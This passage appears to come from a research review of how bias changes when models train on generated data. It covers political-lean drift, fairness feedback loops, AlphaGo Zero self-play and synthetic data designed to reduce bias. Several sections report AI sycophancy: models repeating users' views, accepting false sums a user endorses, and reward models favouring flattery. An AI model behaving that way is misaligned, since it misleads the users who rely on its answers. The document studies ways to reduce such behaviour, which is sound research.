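The researchers generated the articles deterministically, an extreme form of sharpening that could explain much of the drift. They propose a different cause, "bias projection", in which each training update pushes the model further towards a bias it already has. To show that this can happen without sampling error, they simulated the real data and the model as curves on a scale from 0 to 1. The real data's curve was symmetrical and centred on 0.5, and the pre-trained model's had a mean of 0.6. In every round they drew 100,000 samples from the current model, fₜ, and weighted each sample by its probability density under fₜ. The model's curve moved towards 0.6 and narrowed. Without the weights, it stayed where it was.

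The weights account for this result. Samples drawn from fₜ and then weighted by fₜ follow

fₜ₊₁(x) ∝ fₜ(x)²,

and squaring the probabilities is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The simulation uses Beta distributions, a family of curves with two parameters. Weighting the real data, Beta(2, 2), by the pre-trained model, Beta(3, 2), gives Beta(4, 3), which peaks at exactly 0.6. Squaring then produces Beta(7, 5), Beta(13, 9) and so on, each with the same peak but narrower. The simulation therefore confirms that sharpening can amplify a bias in the absence of sampling error. Whether ordinary training sharpens a model in this way is a separate question, which it cannot settle.

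Wang, Wu and their co-authors also looked inside GPT-2 for signs that bias and model collapse have different causes. Across 66 versions of the model, they tested whether changes in the weight of each of its 9,216 neurons correlated with changes in political lean or in text quality. They found 3,243 neurons linked to lean and 1,033 linked to quality, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with separate mechanisms. The evidence is weak, however, because about 460 neurons would pass each test at the significance threshold they used even if none were connected to the outcome, and a correlation does not show that a neuron causes the bias.

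To look for a case in which bias grows without collapse, they started again with only centrist articles and kept 10% real articles in every round. Text quality held up, but the centrist share of the output rose from 73% to 88%, which they count as bias amplification. But all the real articles in this experiment were centrist, so the output was moving closer to the real data. It became more biased only if the target is a balance between left, centre and right.

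In an experiment with tweets by US senators, political lean drifted in several directions. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, made five collections of tweets, ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing, and ran 20 rounds of training on each, with five repetitions. In every round they fine-tuned a fresh model, chosen from four with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on a pool of human and generated tweets. A larger language model rated the political lean of the results.

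| Lean of the human tweets | Change over 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Strongly left-wing | Bias shrank |
| Moderately left-wing | Bias grew |
| Moderately right-wing | Bias reversed |
| Strongly right-wing | Bias shrank |

Neutral tweets gradually replaced strongly partisan ones, while mildly partisan tweets kept their share. All four outcomes could be explained by the output drifting towards a point somewhat to the left of neutral, wherever it starts. This fits the view that the model itself sets the level of bias. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) also fits this view, as it found that gender bias in the output of Google's Gemma-2-2b-it settled within three rounds.

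The two news experiments also suggest that a loop doesn't always exaggerate the majority in its data. GPT-2 moved to the right after training on a balanced collection, and Llama did too, even though 60% of its first articles were left-leaning. These results are not fully independent, because the second team used the same collection of articles and followed the first team's method for classifying them. If that method tends to label clumsy text as right-leaning, it would have inflated both shifts.

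### When groups disappear

A group can also vanish from the output. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot studied this with images in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024). In their first loop, a single generator supplied all the images, and each classifier trained on labels assigned by the previous classifier. In their second, each generator also trained on the previous generator's images. They used two datasets of faces and two of digits, colouring the digits to create a majority and a minority group.

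The most drastic result came from the second loop on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs divided into women and men. The loop used no real photographs after the start, and the smaller group's share of the generated faces eventually fell to zero.

Starting from balanced data did not prevent unfairness. FairFace is a set of photographs with roughly equal numbers of faces from seven racial groups. The first generator learned from these photographs but produced too few faces from every group except white people, and the classifiers then learned from its output. In the first loop, their accuracy at identifying gender fell within ten rounds from 57% to the level of guessing, which is 50%. The largest gap in error rates between groups grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the classifiers started only slightly above guessing, this result is stronger evidence of the damage a poor generator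 can do in one step than of a slow build-up of bias.

Which group or category comes to dominate is hard to predict. With one set of handwritten digits, the generator's output converged on a blur resembling an 8. The task was to separate digits below five from the rest, so the upper category took over, while the two colour groups stayed about equal. With photographs of house numbers, the output came to resemble a 3, and the majority group also took over. For the digits, Wyllie and her co-authors had defined the "beneficial" category as the one that the generator converged on, so its growth is not a finding in itself. They report that other choices made little difference.

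They also found that an evaluator can miss the damage entirely. When they scored each classifier against labels from the previous one, accuracy was close to 100% and the gap between groups was close to zero, because the new classifier had learned the old one's mistakes.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports similar losses in medicine, based on an analysis of more than 800,000 generated items, including clinical notes and medical images. Rare but serious findings such as pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, disappeared from the output, and the patients became disproportionately middle-aged men. In a blinded evaluation, physicians judged records generated after two rounds of training to be clinically useless.

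As a remedy, Wyllie and her co-authors tested a form of algorithmic reparation, an idea that Davis, Williams and Yang proposed in 2021. Instead of treating all groups alike, developers would use AI systems to redress past discrimination, if necessary by favouring the groups that suffered it. The experiment covers only a small part of that proposal. For each batch of training images, the method draws a pool about a quarter larger than it needs and uses models to label every image by group and category. It then picks equal numbers from each combination of group and category as far as the pool allows and fills the remaining places at random.

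In the first loop, the method narrowed the gaps between groups on both sets of digits and on CelebA. It did not help on FairFace, where the pool contained too few faces from the smaller groups. On the handwritten digits, two definitions of fairness gave different results after round 15. The groups' chances of a favourable label continued to converge, but the gap between their error rates widened because the researchers counted errors against the original, skewed labels. In the second loop, balancing the generator's training data usually worked better than balancing the classifier's. But it made fairness worse on the house numbers, perhaps because the method reuses scarce minority examples more often and so exposes them to more rounds of degradation.

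### Image classifiers with real data in the mix

These loops mostly used the previous model's output without selection. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, built a loop closer to normal practice. They kept the real images, added generated images from up to three recent rounds, and filtered out the poor-quality generated ones. They repeated each experiment three times and used several types of classifier. The results differed between the three datasets.

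On handwritten digits in three colours, accuracy generally improved over ten rounds, and the average gap between colours changed little or shrank slightly, whether the colours were evenly or unevenly distributed at the start. Accuracy on the subgroups with the lowest accuracy was less stable. VGG-19, a large classifier, improved on these subgroups when the colours started even and got worse when they started uneven. The smaller AlexNet showed the opposite pattern.

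The second dataset, CIFAR-20/100, contains small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subgroups. Classifiers trained from scratch tended to lose accuracy, by up to 20% for the smallest model, but the differences in recognition between subgroups narrowed for all of them. Classifiers that had already been trained on another large image collection lost accuracy faster, and more of them became less fair.

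Hard ImageNet consists of photographs in which the background reveals what the object is. A classifier can score well by recognising the background alone, so the researchers covered the object and measured how far accuracy fell. Over four rounds of generated images, all the classifiers came to rely less on the background. The generated images had become much less realistic by the third round, and the paper suggests that poor images can weaken a bias by adding noise.

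To explain the differences, Zhang, Liang and their co-authors suggest that each round multiplies the existing bias by some factor A:

Bₜ₊₁ = Aₜ Bₜ.

A bias grows if A is above 1 and shrinks if A is below 1. In their account, A rises when the bias is hard to detect, when the generated images are poor, and when the generator over-produces common cases. It falls when the classifier can better correct for bias. They call this a conjecture and did not estimate any of these quantities, so almost any result could fit the formula.

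### Larger shares, smaller gaps

Across these studies, the direction of change depends partly on the kind of bias. Political lean and a group's share of the output often became more extreme. Gaps in performance between groups widened in some cases and narrowed in others, and they often narrowed as the model got worse. This happened on CIFAR-20/100 and in the last rounds of Proskurina's few-shot recursive loop. Wang, Cai and their co-authors also saw it when they trained models on the models' own answers to mathematics problems, where the gap in accuracy between easy and hard questions tended to shrink. A model that guesses at random performs equally badly for every group, so a narrower gap is progress only if accuracy holds up.

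The language models that trained on their own output in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 2 billion. Researchers fine-tuned them on a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of English texts, whereas developers mix generated text into a far larger and more varied collection. The results are strong evidence that training small models on their own unfiltered output can amplify bias, sometimes within a single round. They give little basis for estimating how quickly, or even in which direction, bias would change in the largest current models.

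## The argument that self-play avoids human bias

In most of the training loops described so far, each model learned to match an earlier model's output, including any skew in it. Self-play in a game works differently because the rules determine who wins. A player with a bad habit tends to lose games because of it, and training on the results weakens the habit. Advocates of self-play argue that a model can overcome human error this way. Their best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory.

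AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play, with only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), who described the system in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, argued that expert data may limit the performance of a system that learns from it.

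### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a probability for each possible move. The second, v, forecasts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network starts with random parameters, so its first forecasts are useless.

Before each move, the program explores possible continuations of the game with a tree search of 1,600 simulations. At every position in a simulation, it picks the move a with the highest value of

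Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average forecast for the positions the move has led to, P(a) is the probability the network gave the move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves the network already rates as likely, but it shrinks as more simulations try a move, so the forecasts matter more and more. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.

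Suppose the network gives a conventional move a probability of 90% and an unusual one 10%, but the positions that follow the unusual move are worth +0.5 on average, compared with 0 for the conventional move. If c is 1, the search first tries the unusual move after about nine simulations and eventually uses about 96% of its 1,600 simulations on it.

The program then plays a move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it chooses in proportion to the number of simulations each move received, and after that it plays the move with the most. When the game ends, the program works out the winner from the rules and records the result as z, which is +1 for the winner's positions and −1 for the loser's. Training adjusts the network to reduce

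(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a.

The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. In the example, the target for the unusual move is 96%, so the next search will start from a better guess. Low-temperature sampling always favours the option that was already more common, but a tree search can favour a rare one if it leads to better positions.

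The search relies on the network's own forecasts, which may be wrong, and the first term corrects them. A forecast of +0.8 for a type of position means winning 90% of games from there. If the network wins only half of them, the average result is 0, and the squared error is smallest when the forecast is also 0.

AlphaGo Zero also keeps rare moves available, whereas a training loop without real data can lose rare cases for good. It mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so the search may try any legal move. Silver and his co-authors also let a new network generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one.

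### Results in Go and chess

The table shows how the programs performed in a tournament with five seconds per move. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

| Program | Trained on human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
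| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

In an earlier run of three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and then beat it 100 games to 0. That score exaggerates the harm done by human data because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate comparison, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points.

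AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, since it used the same learning algorithm and type of network but started from human games. After training for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed board features, so the human games may not account for the whole difference.

The most direct test compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on records of games between human amateurs and the other on three days of self-play. The human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught one. But the self-taught player was stronger within 24 hours of training. According to the paper's table, it also predicted the winners of professional games with lower error (0.177 against 0.207), although the paper's text states the opposite.

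A network trained to predict human moves also learns to predict human mistakes. The human-trained network was less biased than AlphaGo Zero if the target is human play, but more biased if the target is winning. Silver and his co-authors suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common *joseki*, the standard sequences of moves in the corners, and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. The larger network, trained for 40 days, matched professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the three-day network. Much human practice is presumably sound, and a learner that tests moves by their results can find the sound parts independently.

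DeepMind then applied the approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the strongest chess programs of the time evaluated positions with formulas that human experts had refined over several decades. Their program, AlphaZero, had no such formulas. It learned from self-play within 24 hours and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none.

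### Why the score does not depend on opinion

AlphaGo Zero's game result, z, depends only on the final position and the rules, so a win counts as +1 even if every professional thought the winning move was bad. Human raters who judge a model's answers can pass on their preferences to it, but scoring a Go game this way involves no human judgment. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described the program as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

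The developers still gave the program the rules, a network suited to a square grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. They also chose Tromp–Taylor scoring for training, because the scoring systems people use do not give a well-defined score if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries. These choices specify the game and how the program represents it, but they contain no advice on which moves are good.

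The argument that self-play avoids human bias is strongest where a rule can completely define success, as in games. No rule can determine the correct share of women among generated nurses or the quality of a biography. To extend the argument beyond games, its advocates need another source of feedback that does not depend on human opinion.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) propose that training data should come from the world itself. Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain a reward. By "experience" they mean data that an AI agent generates by interacting with its environment, and they expect it to become far more plentiful than human data.

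Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained to imitate human reasoning, or even to match expert answers, may inherit the flawed assumptions behind them. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects, and one trained on thought from 1,000 years ago in terms of the will of God. People moved beyond these ideas by forming hypotheses and running experiments. Without similar contact with reality, Silver and Sutton write, even a sophisticated agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

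Developers often train language models on the ratings of people who read an answer and judge whether it is good. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" because the rater decides before anyone has seen the consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue, so Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. These rewards can still come from people. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted is providing a grounded reward, whereas an expert who assesses the recipe by reading it is prejudging it.

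In principle, this would help with sycophancy. An assistant that gives health advice can win over a rater by agreeing with them, but flattery alone is unlikely to improve a user's resting heart rate, one of the signals Silver and Sutton suggest.

Their main example of progress beyond games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system, which checks each step. In 2024 its results reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof shows that a system can start from human data without being limited by it, though a formal proof, like a game of Go, has a definite test of success.

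Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not move from such closed problems to open-ended ones, where the right reward is unclear. They suggest using a second neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal and adjusts them in response to the user's feedback. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. A small amount of human data would then guide a large amount of independent learning, but human judgement would again help to define success.

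A larger difficulty for social bias is that many of the signals they list, including sales, profit and "likes", record human behaviour. Suppose an agent selects job applicants and its reward is the customer ratings of the people hired. If customers rate women lower than men for the same work, the agent will learn to prefer men, and more experience will reinforce that preference. Experience can correct a false belief about the world, but when the target is a norm such as equal treatment, the bias may come from the world itself.

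### Silver's and Sutton's companies

Both researchers now run companies based on these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London in 2026. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation and has since added six "cofounders", four of them former DeepMind colleagues (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*).

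In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that "has provided an amazing shortcut", and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. According to AI Directory's summary of the interview, he also argued that a model trained on text from a time when most people believed the Earth was flat would probably repeat the belief, since it could not test it.

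*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin of Sequoia Capital, describes the planned system in stricter terms: "No pre-training. No imitation." Sequoia invested in Ineffable, and the quote describes what the company hopes to build. If Ineffable builds such a system, it would be the closest equivalent of AlphaGo Zero outside games, because it would have no human text to inherit bias from.

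Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he had argued in June that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own output, and so cannot make real discoveries. He and Javed want agents that keep learning while they are in use.

Javed and Sutton are less strict than Ineffable about what an agent may start with. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed accepted any amount of pre-training and objected only that models stop learning afterwards. Sutton saw no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning. On this view, an agent may well start with human biases, and the hope is that later experience will correct them.

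### Why they reject synthetic data

When the podcast's host asked whether synthetic data could take AI beyond the limits of the internet, Sutton called it "a big mistake". His answer is a reason not to count Silver, Sutton and Javed as supporters of self-generated data in general.

Javed objected that someone has to decide which synthetic data is good, because a program can easily produce text that makes a model worse. The host replied that developers can measure whether a dataset improves the model. Javed answered that engineers still have to design the dataset. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. Experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly before they could write suitable training data, but they would not have to if the drone learned from its own flights.

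Sutton objects that the data will be wrong. He and Javed hold the "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. A program that generates data can therefore represent only a tiny part of the world. Sutton's examples of what it would miss are the wear in a robot's motors and other people's thoughts.

The host pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to find and fix the places where the simulation differed from real roads. He does not object to simulators that agents build from their own experience, because the agent can correct its simulator whenever a prediction fails.

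AlphaGo Zero's games are also self-generated data, since a model produced every move. They differ from synthetic text because the rules of Go determined what happened after each move and who won. Silver and Sutton's warning about an echo chamber resembles critics' warnings about models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered text. The two camps disagree mainly about how far this kind of feedback can extend beyond Go.

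The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data...* observes that Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. Sutton drew a similar line in the interview. He said that the effect of each move or step is already known in Go and formal mathematics, whereas an agent in the wider world must learn what its actions will do and then plan with that knowledge. His claim that AI had no examples of this is too strong, because MuZero, another DeepMind program that Silver worked on, learned its own model of Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games and planned with it. Javed made the narrower claim that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered itself.

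### Self-play with language models

Several research teams have tried to give language models the kind of feedback AlphaGo Zero had. All the models began with pre-training on human text, so these experiments test whether self-play can improve a model that may already be biased.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both sets and solves programming tasks, and running the code shows whether its answers are correct. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might reverse a list, turning the input 1, 2, 3 into the output 3, 2, 1. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

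The model sets the first two types of task by looking at earlier examples and proposing a new program and input. The computer runs the program to get the true output, and rejects the program if it has invalid syntax, uses unsafe operations or gives different results on different runs. For the third type, the model takes a program from its collection and writes new inputs and a description of what the program does.

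The model then attempts the tasks and earns a reward for each correct answer. For setting a task, it earns 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, but nothing if they all fail. A task solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, and one solved every time earns zero. This reward keeps the tasks near the limit of what the model can do, much as AlphaGo Zero always faces an opponent of its own strength.

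The training used no tasks or answers written by people. It raised average scores on coding and mathematics tests by 5.7 percentage points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The gains in mathematics are more striking because the training used only code.

*SPIRAL* (2025) is closer to the original idea of self-play. A language model plays both sides of simple text-based games for two players, including noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. The reward depends on who wins. Because one side may have an advantage, such as moving first, the training method compares each result with the average for that side of the game, so a player gets little credit for winning from an easy position.

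After training through self-play on Kuhn poker alone, a model with 4 billion parameters improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. It did better than the same model trained on 25,000 records of expert play. This parallels, on a small scale, AlphaGo Zero's advantage over the network trained on human games.

These results support the claim that self-play can teach a language model skills without human examples. They are weaker evidence about bias because the researchers measured reasoning, not social associations. Associating nurses with women does not make a model lose at poker, so the reward does not penalize that association.

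*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to ordinary chatbot requests, where a social bias could affect the quality of an answer. One model alternates between two roles. As the challenger, it writes instructions that are hard to answer well, and as the solver, it answers them. The solver's reward is a score for the answer, and the challenger is rewarded when that score is low. The paper reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, improved on instruction-following tests without any additional data, and did so more effectively than with training methods that used data.

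However, no rule determines whether a chatbot's answer is good, so the scores came from a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The method removes the need for human-written instructions, but if the reward model favors flattery or a stereotype, answers containing it would still score well.

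## Generated data designed to reduce bias

Even when no rule can score a model's output, a developer can choose how the generated data should differ from the model's training data. For example, a model trained on text in which 90% of nurses are women can still write about male nurses when asked. If the developer requests equal numbers of male and female nurses, the generated dataset will be less skewed in this respect than the original.

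Supporters of designed data can accept the results of the experiments on unfiltered output. They argue that a bias persists when nobody specifies what should change, and that generating data makes some changes practical when collecting it would not, because real examples of a rare group can be expensive or hard to find. The specification has to come from outside the model. It can be a set of labels for the group in each example, a rule that two examples should be treated the same, or a written description of how a model should behave.

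### Adding examples of missing groups

Programs that diagnose disease from images often do worse on patients or hospitals that were rare in their training data. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tried to fill these gaps with generated images. They trained a diffusion model on real images labeled with the diagnosis and, in some versions, the patient's sex or another attribute. They then generated images, keeping each disease as common as before but balancing the attribute. When the attribute was sex, for example, an image of a given disease was equally likely to show a man or a woman. They trained the classifier on a mixture of these images and real ones.

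The method can be written as a change to one part of a probability. For an image x, an attribute a and a diagnosis y,

p(x, a, y) = p(x | a, y) × p(a | y) × p(y).

The design changes only the share of each group among patients with a disease. It assumes that the few real images of a group are typical of that group. If a clinic had photographed only severe cases in women, the generator would produce more images of severe cases, and equal numbers of images from each group would not correct the bias.

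The hardest test used photographs of 27 skin conditions. Ktena and colleagues cut the training data until one sex had at most 100 images, and trained the classifier on 75% generated and 25% real images. If a group made up 10% of the real images and half of the generated ones, it would make up 40% of such a mixture (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50%).

Sensitivity here is the proportion of cases of three dangerous skin cancers that the classifier caught. Adding generated images to the real training images raised sensitivity by 27.3% on patients from the same American source and by 63.5% on patients from Australia. It also made the gap between the sexes on the Australian images 7.5 times smaller. Repeating the scarce real images, as the algorithmic reparation method of Wyllie and her co-authors tends to do, narrowed the gap only slightly.

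Two features of the experiment probably make the Australian result look better than it should. The generator was also trained on unlabelled photographs from Australia and Colombia, which were not used to train the other classifiers, so some of the improvement may come from extra real data. The sex that was scarce in training was also the more common one in the Australian test set, so any improvement for that group has a larger effect on the result.

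Three dermatologists examined 488 of the generated images and considered only about half good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis still matched the intended disease 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% dermatologists achieved on real images of the same diseases.

Ktena and colleagues also tested the method on tissue slides from several hospitals, where the classifier had to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and a classifier can fail on colours it has not seen. Combining generated slides with random colour changes reduced the gap in accuracy between hospitals by 20 percentage points. On slides from a hospital absent from the training data, accuracy was 48.5% higher than with no augmentation but only 3.2% higher than with the colour changes alone, so most of the gain came from that much simpler technique.

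In their chest X-ray experiment, the gap between the sexes fell by 44.6% on X-rays from a different source, and the gap between racial groups fell by 31.7% on X-rays from the original source. This is limited evidence for adding missing groups, because the generator received only the diagnosis, not the patient's sex or race, so it could not have balanced the groups deliberately. The best classifier learned from generated images alone. One possible explanation for the smaller gaps is that generated X-rays carry fewer traces of who the patient is, as *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* suggests for a similar result.

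That study compared groups by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it. One model trained on generated X-rays had an AUC gap of 0.014 between racial groups, smaller than the gaps of 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real X-rays. Its gap between age groups was 0.017, but the real-data models had gaps of 0.011 to 0.036, so at least one of them had a smaller gap.

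Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may be unable to produce some combinations of group and disease, or may produce them incorrectly, in which case the classifier would confidently learn the errors. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* addresses part of this risk by discarding generated X-rays that are poor in quality or do not match the requested disease, sex, age and race. This filter cannot correct the original diagnoses. If doctors overlooked a disease in women, the generator would learn to draw those women as healthy.

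### Swapping the group and keeping the rest

Counterfactual augmentation needs no generator. A program copies each sentence and changes only the words that indicate a group:

- The nurse said that she would check the chart.
- The nurse said that he would check the chart.

Suppose a dataset has 100 sentences about nurses, 90 with "she" and 10 with "he", and 100 about surgeons, 15 with "she" and 85 with "he". A model that guesses "nurse" whenever the pronoun is "she" is right 90 times out of 105, or 86% of the time. When the pronoun is "he", the same guess is right 10 times out of 95, or 11% of the time. Adding a copy of every sentence with the pronoun swapped gives 100 sentences for each combination of job and pronoun. The guess is then right 50% of the time for either pronoun, so the pronoun no longer carries any information about the job.

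The developer supplies the rule that changing gender should leave everything else the same. People wrote most of the resulting text, and a word list can produce the rest, so the data is self-generated only when a model does the rewriting. The study of Google's Gemma model applies the same rule to the prompts.

An early use of such data was in coreference resolution, which includes working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The surgeon called the nurse because she needed advice", a system that relies on stereotypes may link "she" to the nurse. Zhao and colleagues tested three systems on such sentences in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (2018). On average, the systems scored 21.1 points higher when the right answer fitted the stereotype. Training on sentences with the gendered words swapped and using word representations with less gender bias removed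 the difference on this test, with little effect on performance on ordinary text. The swapped sentences therefore account for only part of the improvement.

Researchers have since adapted the method for language models, as in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026). Good swaps are harder to make in longer and more varied text. A biography may mention a pregnancy or a women's college, and changing only the pronouns would make it inconsistent. In languages such as Spanish, the articles and adjectives must change with the noun.

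Even a perfect swap of pronouns also leaves in place the indirect signs of gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues found in the biographies they studied. If most people in the data who mention a women's college are nurses, mentioning one still predicts nursing in both the original and swapped copies. Including both copies also gives each occupation an equal split of men and women, so the balanced data would not suit a developer who wants it to match the actual workforce.

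### Teaching a model to ignore a cue

A sycophantic model treats the user's opinion as a clue to the right answer. The developer can train it not to do this with examples in which the opinion doesn't help predict the right answer.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, made such examples from 17 public labeled datasets. A program used a fixed template to turn each item into a claim, for instance that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and to add an invented user who agreed or disagreed with it. The correct response depended only on the label. The model did not write the text, but it did influence which examples remained. Wei and colleagues tested each model on the claims without any opinion attached and removed those it got wrong. If a model cannot tell which claims are true, the correct answers look random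 to it, so it cannot learn from them that the truth is independent of the user's view.

They fine-tuned four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM, with 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. On questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often than before. The training examples included no such questions. Scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, did not fall.

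The effect was larger on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All the models had tended to accept these when the user did. After training, the three larger models rejected nearly all of them, while the smallest accepted every one, perhaps because it had been guessing and the filter could not separate correct guesses from knowledge. When the researchers left out the filter, a model with 62 billion parameters also behaved erratically. The researchers did not test true sums, so a model that had learned to reject every sum would have scored perfectly.

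Consistency training works without the labels. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reason through a multiple-choice question with no hint in the prompt. They then added a hint, such as the user saying they think the answer is B, and trained the model to respond to the new prompt with its original reasoning. They chose the suggested answer at random. With four options, the hint would be right a quarter of the time, so the model could gain nothing by following or systematically avoiding it.

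Chua and colleagues mainly measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. As a control, they trained another copy of GPT-3.5 on its own answers to the prompts without hints. The table gives the results in percentage points for new sets of questions. The figures for "Are you sure?" and the order of the options show how often the model changed its answer.

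| Source of bias | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt contains a wrongly labelled example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

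The bias that the researchers trained against almost disappeared, and the other eight fell by 37% on average. The control, a single round of training on a model's own unfiltered answers, also reduced most of the biases slightly, so such training does not always make a bias worse.

Consistency training reduced bias from the order of the options no more than the control did. Chua and colleagues suggest that the method works by teaching a model to ignore a piece of text, and this bias has no such text to ignore, since two options must always appear in some order. The training also didn't make the model's answers more consistent when GPT-4 reworded the questions.

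Accuracy on the test questions without hints fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%. The control scored 61.1%, so further training of any kind probably explains the loss. The score fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, as one would expect if the model had learned to disregard users' suggestions even when users want them followed.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on newer Google models. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested, and its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

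| Model | Avoided the suggestion | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable of the five, improved least, but it also had the least sycophancy to remove. Irpan and colleagues then replaced its own answers with those GPT-3.5 had given to the same questions for the earlier study. After training on these, Gemini avoided the suggestion only 81.4% of the time, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%. In this case a model's own output was much better training data than text from an older, weaker model.

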